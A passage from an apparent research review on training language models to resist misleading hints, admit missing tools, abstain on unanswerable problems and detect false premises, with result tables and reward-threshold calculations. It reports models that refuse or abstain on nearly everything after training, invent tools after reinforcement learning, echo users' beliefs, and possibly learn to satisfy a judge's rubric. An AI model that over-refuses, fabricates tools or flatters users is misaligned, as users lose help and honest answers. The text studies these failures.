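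The table compares this balanced DPO with three alternatives. "Misleading-only DPO" used only the misleading versions of the questions, and "fine-tuning" used all four versions but only the chosen replies. The first three columns of figures show accuracy. The last shows how many questions a model got wrong after a misleading hint, out of those it answered correctly without any hint.

| Model | Method | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Answers overturned |
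|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| | Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| | Misleading-only DPO | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| | Balanced DPO | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| | Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
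| | Fine-tuning | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
| | Misleading-only DPO | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| | Balanced DPO | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

DPO on misleading hints alone lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 22 points when the hint was correct. The model did worse with a correct hint than with none, so it had apparently learned to avoid whatever answer a hint suggested, which is much like challenging every premise. The same training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by less than 3 points.

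Balanced DPO avoided these losses and worked about as well against misleading hints. Both models still did better with a correct hint than without one, so they hadn't just learned to ignore hints. Matching the pairs also mattered, since Qwen3-4B's accuracy after misleading hints was only 72.7% with unmatched or random pairs.

The rejected replies added little resistance to misleading hints, since fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone did about as well. On Qwen3-4B, a warning in the prompt also did about as well. The main advantage of balanced DPO was that it better preserved ordinary performance, especially for Llama-3.2-3B with correct hints. Each result comes from one training run, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

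False premises are harder than hints in one respect, because a false-premise question needs a correction while its paired question needs a direct answer. With hints, the same correct solution is the best reply to all four versions of a question. Balanced DPO also barely reduced sycophancy. On 300 questions that tested whether a model echoes the user's stated belief, Qwen3-4B did so 18.0% of the time before and after training, and Llama-3.2-3B went from 14.3% to 14.0%.

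### Admitting that a tool is missing

Models that can call external tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, sometimes invent tools they don't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two kinds of request. Some named a specific tool when the model had none, which presupposed that the model had that tool. Others needed a tool but didn't name one, and the model had only an irrelevant tool, which is closer to a missing premise than a false one.

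The training used DPO with two kinds of preference pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen reply acknowledged this and the rejected reply invented the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen reply used it and the rejected reply evasively refused. The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning on tool use. The task reward in the table measures how well the model uses tools on a separate set of problems.

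| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool only | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With added DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced tool invention far more than the instruction did, but it erased nearly half of the improvement in task reward from reinforcement learning. Even after DPO, the model invented or misused tools more often than the original model did.

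In the pairs with an available tool, the rejected replies were refusals, so these pairs may have encouraged the model to use its tools but not necessarily to use them well. False-premise training could have the same weakness. A true-premise pair that contrasts a direct answer with a needless challenge discourages the challenge but doesn't penalize a wrong direct answer. Developers could add pairs that contrast a correct direct answer with an incorrect one.

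## Reinforcement learning rewards for recognising unanswerable problems

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Nobody has to write the ideal reply in advance. Developers rely on this method for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The score, called the reward, determines what the model learns, including whether it learns to say that a question has no answer. Most research on rewards for recognising unanswerable questions concerns missing premises or facts the model doesn't know. Researchers have yet to show that it applies to false factual premises, such as the one in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?"

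### Why paying only for correct answers teaches guessing

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a grader gives only 1 or 0 and always gives abstentions 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular test sets they examined use this grading, so developers who compare models by these scores also favour guessing.

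Reinforcement learning on only solvable problems makes a model less likely to refuse unanswerable ones, because it never meets a case in which answering is a mistake. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using maths word problems that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of them before reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems and 8% afterwards.

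### The abstention threshold

A reward with three values can make abstaining worthwhile. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention r. If the model's chance of being right is p, then on average:

reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Answering is the better choice when 2p − 1 is greater than r, which means:

p > (1 + r) / 2

When the reward for abstaining is r = 0, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With r = 0.3, its chance of being right must be above 65%. A model with a 60% chance would earn 0.2 on average by answering, so it should answer when r = 0 and abstain when r = 0.3. With r = −1, abstaining earns the same reward as an error and the threshold falls to zero, so the model is again rewarded for guessing.

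Kalai and colleagues reach the same rule by fixing the reward for abstaining at 0 and changing the penalty for errors. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 for 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. They propose stating the threshold in each test question's instructions. A single model could then adapt to both a medical application that needs 90% confidence and a quiz that rewards any guess.

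In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how the rule works in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With r = 0, a group with one correct answer, two wrong answers and one abstention has an average reward of −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the group instead has two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. But if abstentions score −1, as errors do, all replies in a group of wrong answers and abstentions score the same, and the model learns nothing from them.

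### What happens as the reward for abstaining rises

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r while training two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula, and the other figures are percentages of test questions.

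| r | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

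As the formula predicts, higher values of r brought more abstentions and fewer wrong answers. At r = −0.5, where even a blind guess among four options does as well on average as abstaining, neither model ever abstained.

The benefits are less clear. Training with r = 0 did not change Qwen's share of wrong answers, but lowered its share of correct ones by about 10 points. Raising r to 0.3 lowered both shares by 17 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

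The rewards help explain Granite's collapse at r = 0.3. Abstaining on everything earns 0.3 per question, while answering as it did at r = 0 would have earned about 0.32, so the model had little incentive to be selective. Recovery is also difficult. *KARL* (2026) describes the same collapse with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where learning stops once every reply in a group is an abstention because all of them score the same.

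Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem on open-ended maths. Before training, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" (0.03% of the time), so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce, and it still never abstained after training with r = −0.25. They then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model to abstain on problems it had got wrong. With this step, abstention ranged from 5% at r = −0.95 to 96% at r = 0. At r = 0 the model answered only 2% of problems correctly, down from about half before any training. The threshold describes how a model with accurate estimates of its chances of answering correctly should behave, but a trained model can behave very differently.

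Wei and colleagues had better results training larger models with r = 0. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers barely changed (32.1% to 31.0%). Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its correct answers fell by 4 percentage points. When training scored abstentions the same as errors, Llama stopped abstaining and answered 63.3% of the questions wrongly.

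### Mixing in problems that have no answer

A model can abstain because it doesn't know an answer or because no answer exists. To teach models to recognise the second case, Shi and colleagues made unanswerable versions of competition maths problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini delete a key condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. In one example, three named children share 600 marbles and the problem asks how many Johnson has, although he isn't one of them. They told o3-mini not to use giveaway words such as "unspecified".

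Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% of them sound. Some of the problems with unsound edits may still have had answers, in which case training rewarded the model for not answering them.

The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The table compares training on only solvable problems with training in which unanswerable versions replaced 10% of them. SUM is the new set, UMWP contains maths word problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions. GSM8K and AMC 2023 contain solvable maths problems.

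| Model | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | SUM refused | GSM8K correct | AMC 2023 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

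After training that included a small share of unanswerable problems, the three larger models went from almost never refusing such problems to refusing them most of the time. Their scores fell by 2 to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 8 points on AMC 2023, though AMC 2023 has only 40 problems.

The SelfAware results are the most surprising, because the models were trained only on maths and SelfAware includes questions such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The test can't establish this, because all the solvable problems they used were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. Adding answerable factual questions would have shown whether the models refused those too.

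### How much unanswerable material to use

A simple calculation shows why the mixture matters. Suppose the model can't tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, and let u be the share of unanswerable problems in training. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, refusing earns u on average. Answering earns (1 − u) × q, where q is the model's chance of solving a solvable problem. Refusing is then the better choice when:

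q < u / (1 − u)

If 10% of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing earns more reward than answering only on problems the model has less than an 11% chance of solving. At 30%, that threshold rises to 43%. At 50%, refusing everything earns at least as much as answering. Real models can partly tell the two kinds of problem apart, so this mixture still pushes them towards refusing, but less strongly.

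The experiments broadly agree. Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer than 20% of unanswerable problems when they made up 1% of its training problems, about 80% at 10%, and about 95% at 30% or 50%. Its average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training to 45% when they made up half. Llama's fell from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hardly changed. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not learn to refuse until the share reached 30%, so no single share suits every model.

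### Paying for the reason as well

A user who is told only "I don't know" doesn't learn what is wrong with the question, so *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) splits the reward. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a small judge model finds that its explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention −1. The paper's definition of unanswerable includes false premises and contradictions as well as missing conditions, but all the reinforcement learning questions came from SUM.

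The penalty of −1 guards against needless refusals. Suppose a model has no hope of solving a problem but could explain what might be wrong with it. Without the penalty, refusing has a positive expected reward even if the problem is very probably sound. With the penalty, refusing pays only if the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The results on Abstain-Test, their main test set, show the difference:

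| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

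With the full penalty, this 3-billion-parameter model gave the right reason more often than the far larger DeepSeek-V3, which did so 50.1% of the time. Liang and colleagues emphasize that accuracy on answerable questions also rose. But the last row shows that training without unanswerable questions would have raised that accuracy by another 10 points and almost eliminated needless refusals.

The reward for explanations mattered much less than the supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model still gave the right reason 50.2% of the time without that reward, but only 8.5% of the time without the fine-tuning. As with Granite's abstentions, the reward could do little until the model sometimes produced the behaviour being rewarded.

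Liang and colleagues also tested the model on Abstain-QA, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions that it hadn't trained on. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless refusals from 15.3% to 16.8%. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence of judgement than a high refusal rate on unanswerable questions alone.

### ACA-RL: asking, answering conditionally or abstaining

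When a problem lacks one number, a model can often do more than refuse. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, introduced ACA-RL, which rewards the model most for asking for the missing premise, a form of help that a bare refusal doesn't offer. They made 120,000 training problems in four steps:

1. A language model splits a solvable problem into its background, its conditions and its question. In one problem, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest, gaining 5 points for each correct answer and losing 2 for each wrong one. She scores 29, and the question is how many she got right.
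2. The model writes out a solution and turns it into a reasoning graph, a diagram whose arrows lead from the conditions through intermediate conclusions to the answer.
3. The model picks a condition on the path to the answer and removes or alters it. In this case it deletes the numbers of points gained and lost. It also records what is now missing.
4. The model rewrites the problem so that it reads naturally, and a filter discards any version that still has a definite answer.

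The graph makes it likely that the deleted condition was necessary, which random deletion would not do. Experts labelled 556 candidate problems to check the filter, and 94.4% of those it passed as unanswerable were unanswerable.

During training, a judge model sorts each reply to such a problem into one of five categories. The sample replies below are invented.

| Behaviour | Reply to the Olivia problem | Training reward | Benchmark score |
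|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | "How many points does each right or wrong answer gain or lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Conditional answer | "If a right answer gains a points and a wrong one loses b, she got (29 + 10b)/(a + b) right." | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstaining | "There isn't enough information to tell." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost, she got 7 right." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silent invention | "She got 7 right." | −1.0 | 0 |

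The reward rises by 1.3 when the model abstains instead of silently inventing information, but by only another 0.7 when it asks a question instead of abstaining. This may be one reason abstentions appeared early in training, before questions and conditional answers replaced some of them.

Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL, in which about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise, with two other kinds of reinforcement learning. Answer-only training used only solvable problems. Refusal training used the same missing-premise problems as ACA-RL but rewarded "I don't know", following Shi and colleagues. The behaviour score is the average benchmark score on 274 held-out problems that people had checked. The other columns show accuracy on solvable maths.

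| Model | Training | Behaviour score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer-only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| | Refusal | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| | ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer-only | 5.3 | 94.8% | 69.2% |
| | Refusal | 49.4 | 89.7% | 67.3% |
| | ACA-RL | 57.2 | 90.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer-only | 6.2 | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| | Refusal | 51.3 | 83.3% | 4.3% |
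| | ACA-RL | 53.6 | 81.4% | 4.2% |

Both methods that used missing-premise problems greatly reduced invention, but ACA-RL's advantage over refusal training is much smaller. Qwen3-8B's score of 51.7 is barely better than the 50 a program would get by always abstaining. Its 3-point lead over refusal training equals about 33 of the 274 replies moving up one category. Qwen3-14B's lead of nearly 8 points is more convincing. ACA-RL also preserved more GSM8K accuracy than refusal training on the Qwen models, but less on Llama.

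The training reward and the benchmark use the same rubric, with the same five categories in the same order. The test problems are new, but a model trained to prefer these behaviours has a scoring advantage over one trained to refuse. People agreed with the benchmark's judge on 95% to 98% of sampled replies from GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model, but the check didn't cover models trained with ACA-RL, which might have learned to satisfy a judge without being more helpful. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the shared rubric and call for independent scoring.

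ACA-RL's training data also resembles its benchmark, because both came from the reasoning-graph method. With the same amount of data, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after training on problems from that method and 47.4 after training on SUM. The similarity between the training and benchmark problems may explain part of this difference.

Some of the gap between answer-only training and the other methods may be due to the prompt. When told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, the answer-only version of Qwen3-8B scored 74% for abstaining on UMWP. Its behaviour score on the same set was only 8.8, which means that at most 18% of the replies behind that score could have been abstentions or better. A different prompt, which asked the model to express its uncertainty, helped much less, with a behaviour score of 9.6 on the main benchmark.

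Tong and colleagues also varied the share of missing-premise problems, using shorter runs on 10,000 training problems:

| Share lacking a premise | Behaviour score | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Increasing the share of training problems with missing premises from 10% to 30% raised the behaviour score by 15 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points on each maths test. Increasing it to 50% raised the behaviour score by another 9 points but lowered accuracy by about 8 more on both tests. Tong and colleagues chose 30% as a compromise. Real users may omit premises far less often than that, and a developer who expects mostly complete questions might accept a lower behaviour score to keep more accuracy.

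### From missing premises to false ones

A careful reader can find missing information in a maths problem by trying to solve it, but noticing the error in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" requires knowing who founded Google. Practice at finding gaps in maths problems may therefore do little to help a model detect false factual premises.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably enable models to handle false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* reports that reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2% to 11%. When the models went wrong, a factual error early in the reasoning often led to a coherent but false conclusion.

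The ACA-RL rubric doesn't suit these questions either, because it has no category for a correction. "If Zuckerberg started Google, he did so in 1998" has the form of a conditional answer but doesn't correct the error. Asking whether the user meant Facebook would be more useful, but the user still wouldn't learn who founded Google.

Liang and colleagues' split reward would be easier to adapt. A model could receive some reward for challenging a false premise, more for stating the correct fact, and a penalty for challenging a true premise. The same threshold calculation applies. If a justified challenge earns 1, an unjustified one loses c, and not challenging earns 0, the model should challenge a premise only when the probability that it is false exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 3 would set that threshold at 75%.

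Such a reward requires a judge with access to the facts. Wang and colleagues found that systems which check premises often reject true ones because they can't verify them. A judge with the same weakness would reward the model for flagging true premises. The judge should therefore be given the correct answer, as in preference training, and FalseQA's question pairs supply it. Training on those pairs with this reward, then testing on false and true premises from another collection, would show whether the gains on missing premises carry over to false ones.

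## Extracting the assumptions in a question

Training changes how a model replies to a question as a whole. Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and first extracts the question's assumptions as separate sentences that a program or a second model can check. If one is false, the system can also identify which mistake to correct. But it can only check the assumptions it extracts.

### Words that signal a presupposition

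In linguistics, a trigger is a word or construction that introduces a presupposition. The word "stop" in "When did the factory stop making cars?" presupposes that the factory used to make them. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), a study of how the wording of questions affects language models, gives the example "Why did the model fail again?", where "again" presupposes an earlier failure. Factive verbs, such as "realise", "discover" and "prove", presuppose that the clause after them is true, so "When did astronomers realise that the Sun rotates?" presupposes that it does. A definite description such as "the king of France" presupposes that there is such a person and, on the traditional view, only one.

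A sentence usually keeps its presuppositions when a speaker negates it or turns it into a question. "I like my sister," "I don't like my sister," and "Why don't I like my sister?" all presuppose that the speaker has a sister.

"Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" takes several things for granted:

- Some linguist invented the lightbulb ("which linguist").
- Only one linguist did so (the singular "linguist").
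- The lightbulb exists ("the").
- "The lightbulb" refers to one particular thing ("the" again).

The first assumption is false, so the second is too. When Kim and colleagues searched for the question in January 2021, Google returned "Thomas Edison", who wasn't a linguist. That would be a reasonable answer to "Who invented the lightbulb?", which presupposes only that somebody did.

### Kim et al.'s pipeline

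An early version of this approach dealt with questions about pictures. *The Promise of Premise* (2017) broke "What color is the cat's tie?" into premises such as "cat" and "tie", trained a model to find any that didn't match the picture, and used a template to explain the mismatch. For text questions, later work mostly follows the pipeline that Kim and colleagues published in 2021. It has three steps:

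1. **Generate.** A parser groups the words of the question into phrases. For each trigger, a rule copies the relevant words into a template to make a presupposition.
2. **Verify.** A model compares each presupposition with a Wikipedia page linked to the question and labels it verifiable or not.
3. **Explain.** The program adds the unverifiable presupposition to a stock opening, "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that…"

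Kim and colleagues chose triggers that were common in Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches. They left out adverbs such as "too", "also" and "again" because these were rare. The table illustrates some of their rules.

| Trigger | Question | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who sings It's a Hard Knock Life? | There is someone that sings It's a Hard Knock Life |
| Why | Why did Jean Valjean take care of Cosette? | Jean Valjean took care of Cosette |
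| The | When is the year of the cat in Chinese zodiac? | "Year of the cat in Chinese zodiac" exists |
| Possessive 's | What do the colors on Ecuador's flag mean? | "Ecuador" has "flag" |
| Factive verb | When was it discovered that the Sun rotates? | The Sun rotates |
| Time clause | How old was Macbeth when he died in the play? | He died in the play |

The Chinese zodiac has no year of the cat, so in that case the rule for "the" isolates the error exactly.

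To test the first step, one of the researchers checked 162 presuppositions generated from 53 questions and judged 134 (82.7%) valid. Of the rest, 18 were ungrammatical and 10 were grammatical but not presupposed by the question. For example, the possessive rule turns "bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree. The check didn't measure how many presuppositions the rules missed.

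Verification worked less well. Two of the researchers labelled 462 presuppositions by hand, after fixing any that the generator had garbled. Most of the methods they tested use natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one text follows from another. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two labels, so a method that ignores the rarer label scores poorly.

| Verification method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
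|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | 78% | 0.44 |
| Existing fact-verification model | 66% | 0.54 |
| Best existing NLI model | 73% | 0.55 |
| NLI model with extra training on presuppositions | 76% | 0.58 |
| The same, also using presuppositions extracted from the page | 79% | 0.60 |

The best method was only one point more accurate than always choosing the more common label, though its macro F1 was much higher. In the full pipeline, it would also have to handle the generator's errors. The task is hard partly because reference works seldom mention what doesn't exist. For example, the confectionery company Mars has no stock symbol because it isn't publicly traded, but an article about it may never mention stock symbols. The standard opening sentence of the response is therefore limited to stating that the system couldn't verify the presupposition.

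Kim and colleagues also gave the presuppositions and their labels to a model that finds answers in a page. Its accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%, and they attribute the small gain mainly to the unreliable labels. The model got the question of who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office* right only with these additions. Without them, it named Julia Davis, who voiced a woman he arranged to meet.

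The pipeline's explanations still seemed worth pursuing, because participants in a user study preferred hand-polished versions of them to "This question is unanswerable" alone.

### PreWoMe: presuppositions as notes

*PreWoMe* replaced the parser and rules with prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, with no further training. For "Who is the only Indian to win the Oscar for music?", it works like this:

1. The model sees six example questions with their presuppositions, then lists those of the new question: the Oscars have a music category, and only one Indian has won it. The program adds a fixed item, that the question has a clear and single answer.
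2. From the question and the list, the model writes two notes. The "feedback" identifies the false presupposition, that there is only one Indian winner. The "action" is an instruction to correct it and answer accordingly.
3. The model writes its answer with the question and both notes in front of it.

The fixed item lets the same steps handle ambiguous questions. Italy and Ethiopia fought two wars with different winners, so a question about who won "the war" between them has no single answer, and the note includes an instruction to give both answers.

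The researchers tested the method on 285 false-premise questions from (QA)², 948 ambiguous questions and 497 biomedical questions that they treated as ordinary. They compared it with the same model given six example answers but no notes. With GPT-4, the method raised the ROUGE-L score from 22.8 to 28.3 on the false-premise questions and from 20.5 to 22.1 on the biomedical questions. ROUGE-L compares only wording, so these gains are indirect evidence of better corrections.

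Neither the list nor the notes helped much alone. GPT-4 scored 22.9 on the false-premise questions without the list, and 23.3 with the list but no notes. The quality of the notes also mattered. GPT-3.5's own notes improved its answers to false-premise questions but made its answers to the other two kinds worse, whereas notes written by GPT-4 improved all three.

The researchers checked 395 of the extracted presuppositions and found 391 valid, a great improvement on the 2021 rules. Yet GPT-4 noted a false presupposition, other than the fixed item, in only 74.4% of the false-premise questions. It treated 11.6% as ordinary and 14.0% as ambiguous. In the missed cases, either the list omitted the false presupposition or GPT-4 failed to identify it as false, and the published figures don't separate the two.

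### Wang and Blanco: atomic assumptions

Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, split a question into atomic assumptions, short sentences that each make one claim:

1. GPT-4o sees four worked examples and lists the explicit and implicit assumptions in the question. The prompt tells it to consider the asker's intention. It produces 4.7 assumptions per question on average.
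2. In one version, a search adds up to ten relevant sentences from Wikipedia.
3. A model labels each assumption true or false.
4. If any assumption is false, the system classes the question as having a false premise. The labelled list then serves as the answer.

They also used GPT-4 to turn questions into statements, so that "How do hashing functions avoid collisions?" became "Hashing functions can avoid collisions." Judging the statement usually worked slightly worse than judging the question, which they attributed to losing information about what the asker assumed. Extracting assumptions from the question also gave better results than extracting them from the statement. In a later comparison, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen extracted them from the statement, so their results for this method may not match the original ones.

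The table shows accuracy on (QA)² and FalseQA, and F1 (which combines precision and recall) on CREPE. GPT-4o extracted the assumptions in every test, and the model named in the table judged them.

| Model | What it judged | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Question | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| | Question with evidence | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| | Assumptions | 71.4 | 69.5 | 82.9 |
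| | Assumptions with evidence | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question | 55.4 | 52.5 | 72.9 |
| | Question with evidence | 63.3 | 62.3 | 77.7 |
| | Assumptions | 60.5 | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| | Assumptions with evidence | 65.8 | 70.1 | 85.4 |

Without documents as evidence, splitting the question into its assumptions raised GPT-4o's score by 7 points on CREPE and 9 on FalseQA. This fits earlier findings that models often have the relevant fact but don't apply it when a question assumes the opposite. With evidence but without fine-tuning, GPT-4o came close to the accuracy Hu and colleagues got by fine-tuning MACAW on FalseQA. On (QA)², splitting the question made GPT-4o slightly worse with or without evidence, but Llama 3 70B improved on all three datasets.

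The quality of the extraction matters too. When Mistral 7B judged assumptions extracted by GPT-4o, with evidence, it scored 53.6 on CREPE, but it scored 31.8 when it judged assumptions it had extracted itself. Llama 3 70B lost only about a point on CREPE when it did its own extraction, though it lost 6 on FalseQA.

### Three ways a list can go wrong

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen used an extraction prompt in 2026 that is typical of current practice. They told the model that presuppositions can be true or false, explicit or implicit, and that every question has at least one. They also gave it worked examples and asked for one presupposition per line.

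People who ask "When did they stop using lead in pencils?" have probably been misled by the name, since pencil "lead" is graphite. A good list of the question's assumptions would include the claim that pencils once contained lead, which is the decisive error. Wang and Blanco show their method finding this assumption, along with the assumptions that pencils no longer contain lead and that people stopped using it at a particular time.

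The 2021 rules did not cover "stop", so they would produce only the claim that "they" stopped using lead in pencils at some point. A good checker would reject this claim, but a reply that it "could not verify" that people had stopped might leave the user thinking that pencils still contain lead.

These invented outputs show how a language model's list could fail:

| Failure | Output | Likely result |
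|---|---|---|
| Decisive assumption missed | Only "Pencils no longer contain lead" | The list passes the check and the model supplies a date |
| Trivial assumption listed | "Pencils exist" | The system spends a check on something nobody doubts |
| Assumption invented | "Lead pencils poisoned many children" | The model corrects something the user never assumed |

Missing an assumption is the most harmful extraction error, because even a perfect fact-checker can't reject a claim it never receives. Wang and Blanco's paper includes a possible example, the question "Why are ice cubes mostly clear but icebergs are white?" They label the question as having a false assumption but mark all four assumptions they list for it as true, so under their own rule it would count as having none.

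A system can also challenge the wrong assumption. GPT-3.5, using the *PreWoMe* method, was asked who won Muhammad Ali's fight with Michael Dokes and replied that the two had never fought professionally. They had fought a three-round exhibition in 1977 that ended with no decision, so the useful correction was that nobody won.

Wang and Blanco didn't measure how many assumptions GPT-4o missed, because they saw no way to define a complete list. They ask, for example, whether the ice question's list should include the fact that water can freeze into a cube. Several test sets record the false premise in each question, so researchers could avoid this problem by counting only how often the extracted list contains that premise.

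Trivial assumptions are mostly harmless, but each gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If the checker wrongly rejects a true assumption with probability e, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly challenge a sound question with n assumptions with probability:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 5% error rate per assumption and independent errors, the chance of at least one error is 14% for three assumptions and 23% for five. Telling the model that every question has a presupposition probably makes this worse. *What Makes a Good Query?* classes "Define inflation" as having no presupposed event or state, yet the prompt would require the model to list something. Filtering out obvious assumptions might also remove false ones. For example, "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" assumes that a fault can erupt, which a filter might discard as background.

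Invented assumptions are less common with large models. In samples of 200 questions from each test set, Wang and Blanco judged 95% to 98% of GPT-4o's assumptions valid, compared with 87% to 90% for Llama 3 70B and 75% to 83% for Mistral 7B. One worked example in their prompt makes a similar mistake by deriving "Fish can survive without oxygen" from "How do betta fish survive without oxygen?", which is about only one kind of fish. The claim is false for betta fish too, so the error is harmless there. But the same overgeneralization could turn a sound question, such as "How do mudskippers survive out of water?", into a claim about all fish that a checker would reject. However, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen attribute most needless challenges to the fact-checking step rather than to badly extracted assumptions.

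### Assumptions that depend on the asker's purpose

Even with more triggers, rules based on wording couldn't produce a claim about anything the question doesn't mention, because each rule builds its presupposition from the question's words and a fixed template. For the forum question about how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands, the 2021 rules would produce the claims that martial artists do this and that there is some way they do it, both of which are true. The rules would miss the mistaken assumption that the blocks are very strong, because the question doesn't mention their strength.

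Wang and Blanco give another example, "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" Its wording presupposes that the Moon is sometimes visible by day, which is true and which the asker has presumably noticed. The false assumption is that the Moon should appear only at night, which explains why the asker finds the sight puzzling. Similarly, someone who asks why bald people can grow beards probably thinks that scalp hair and facial hair are the same.

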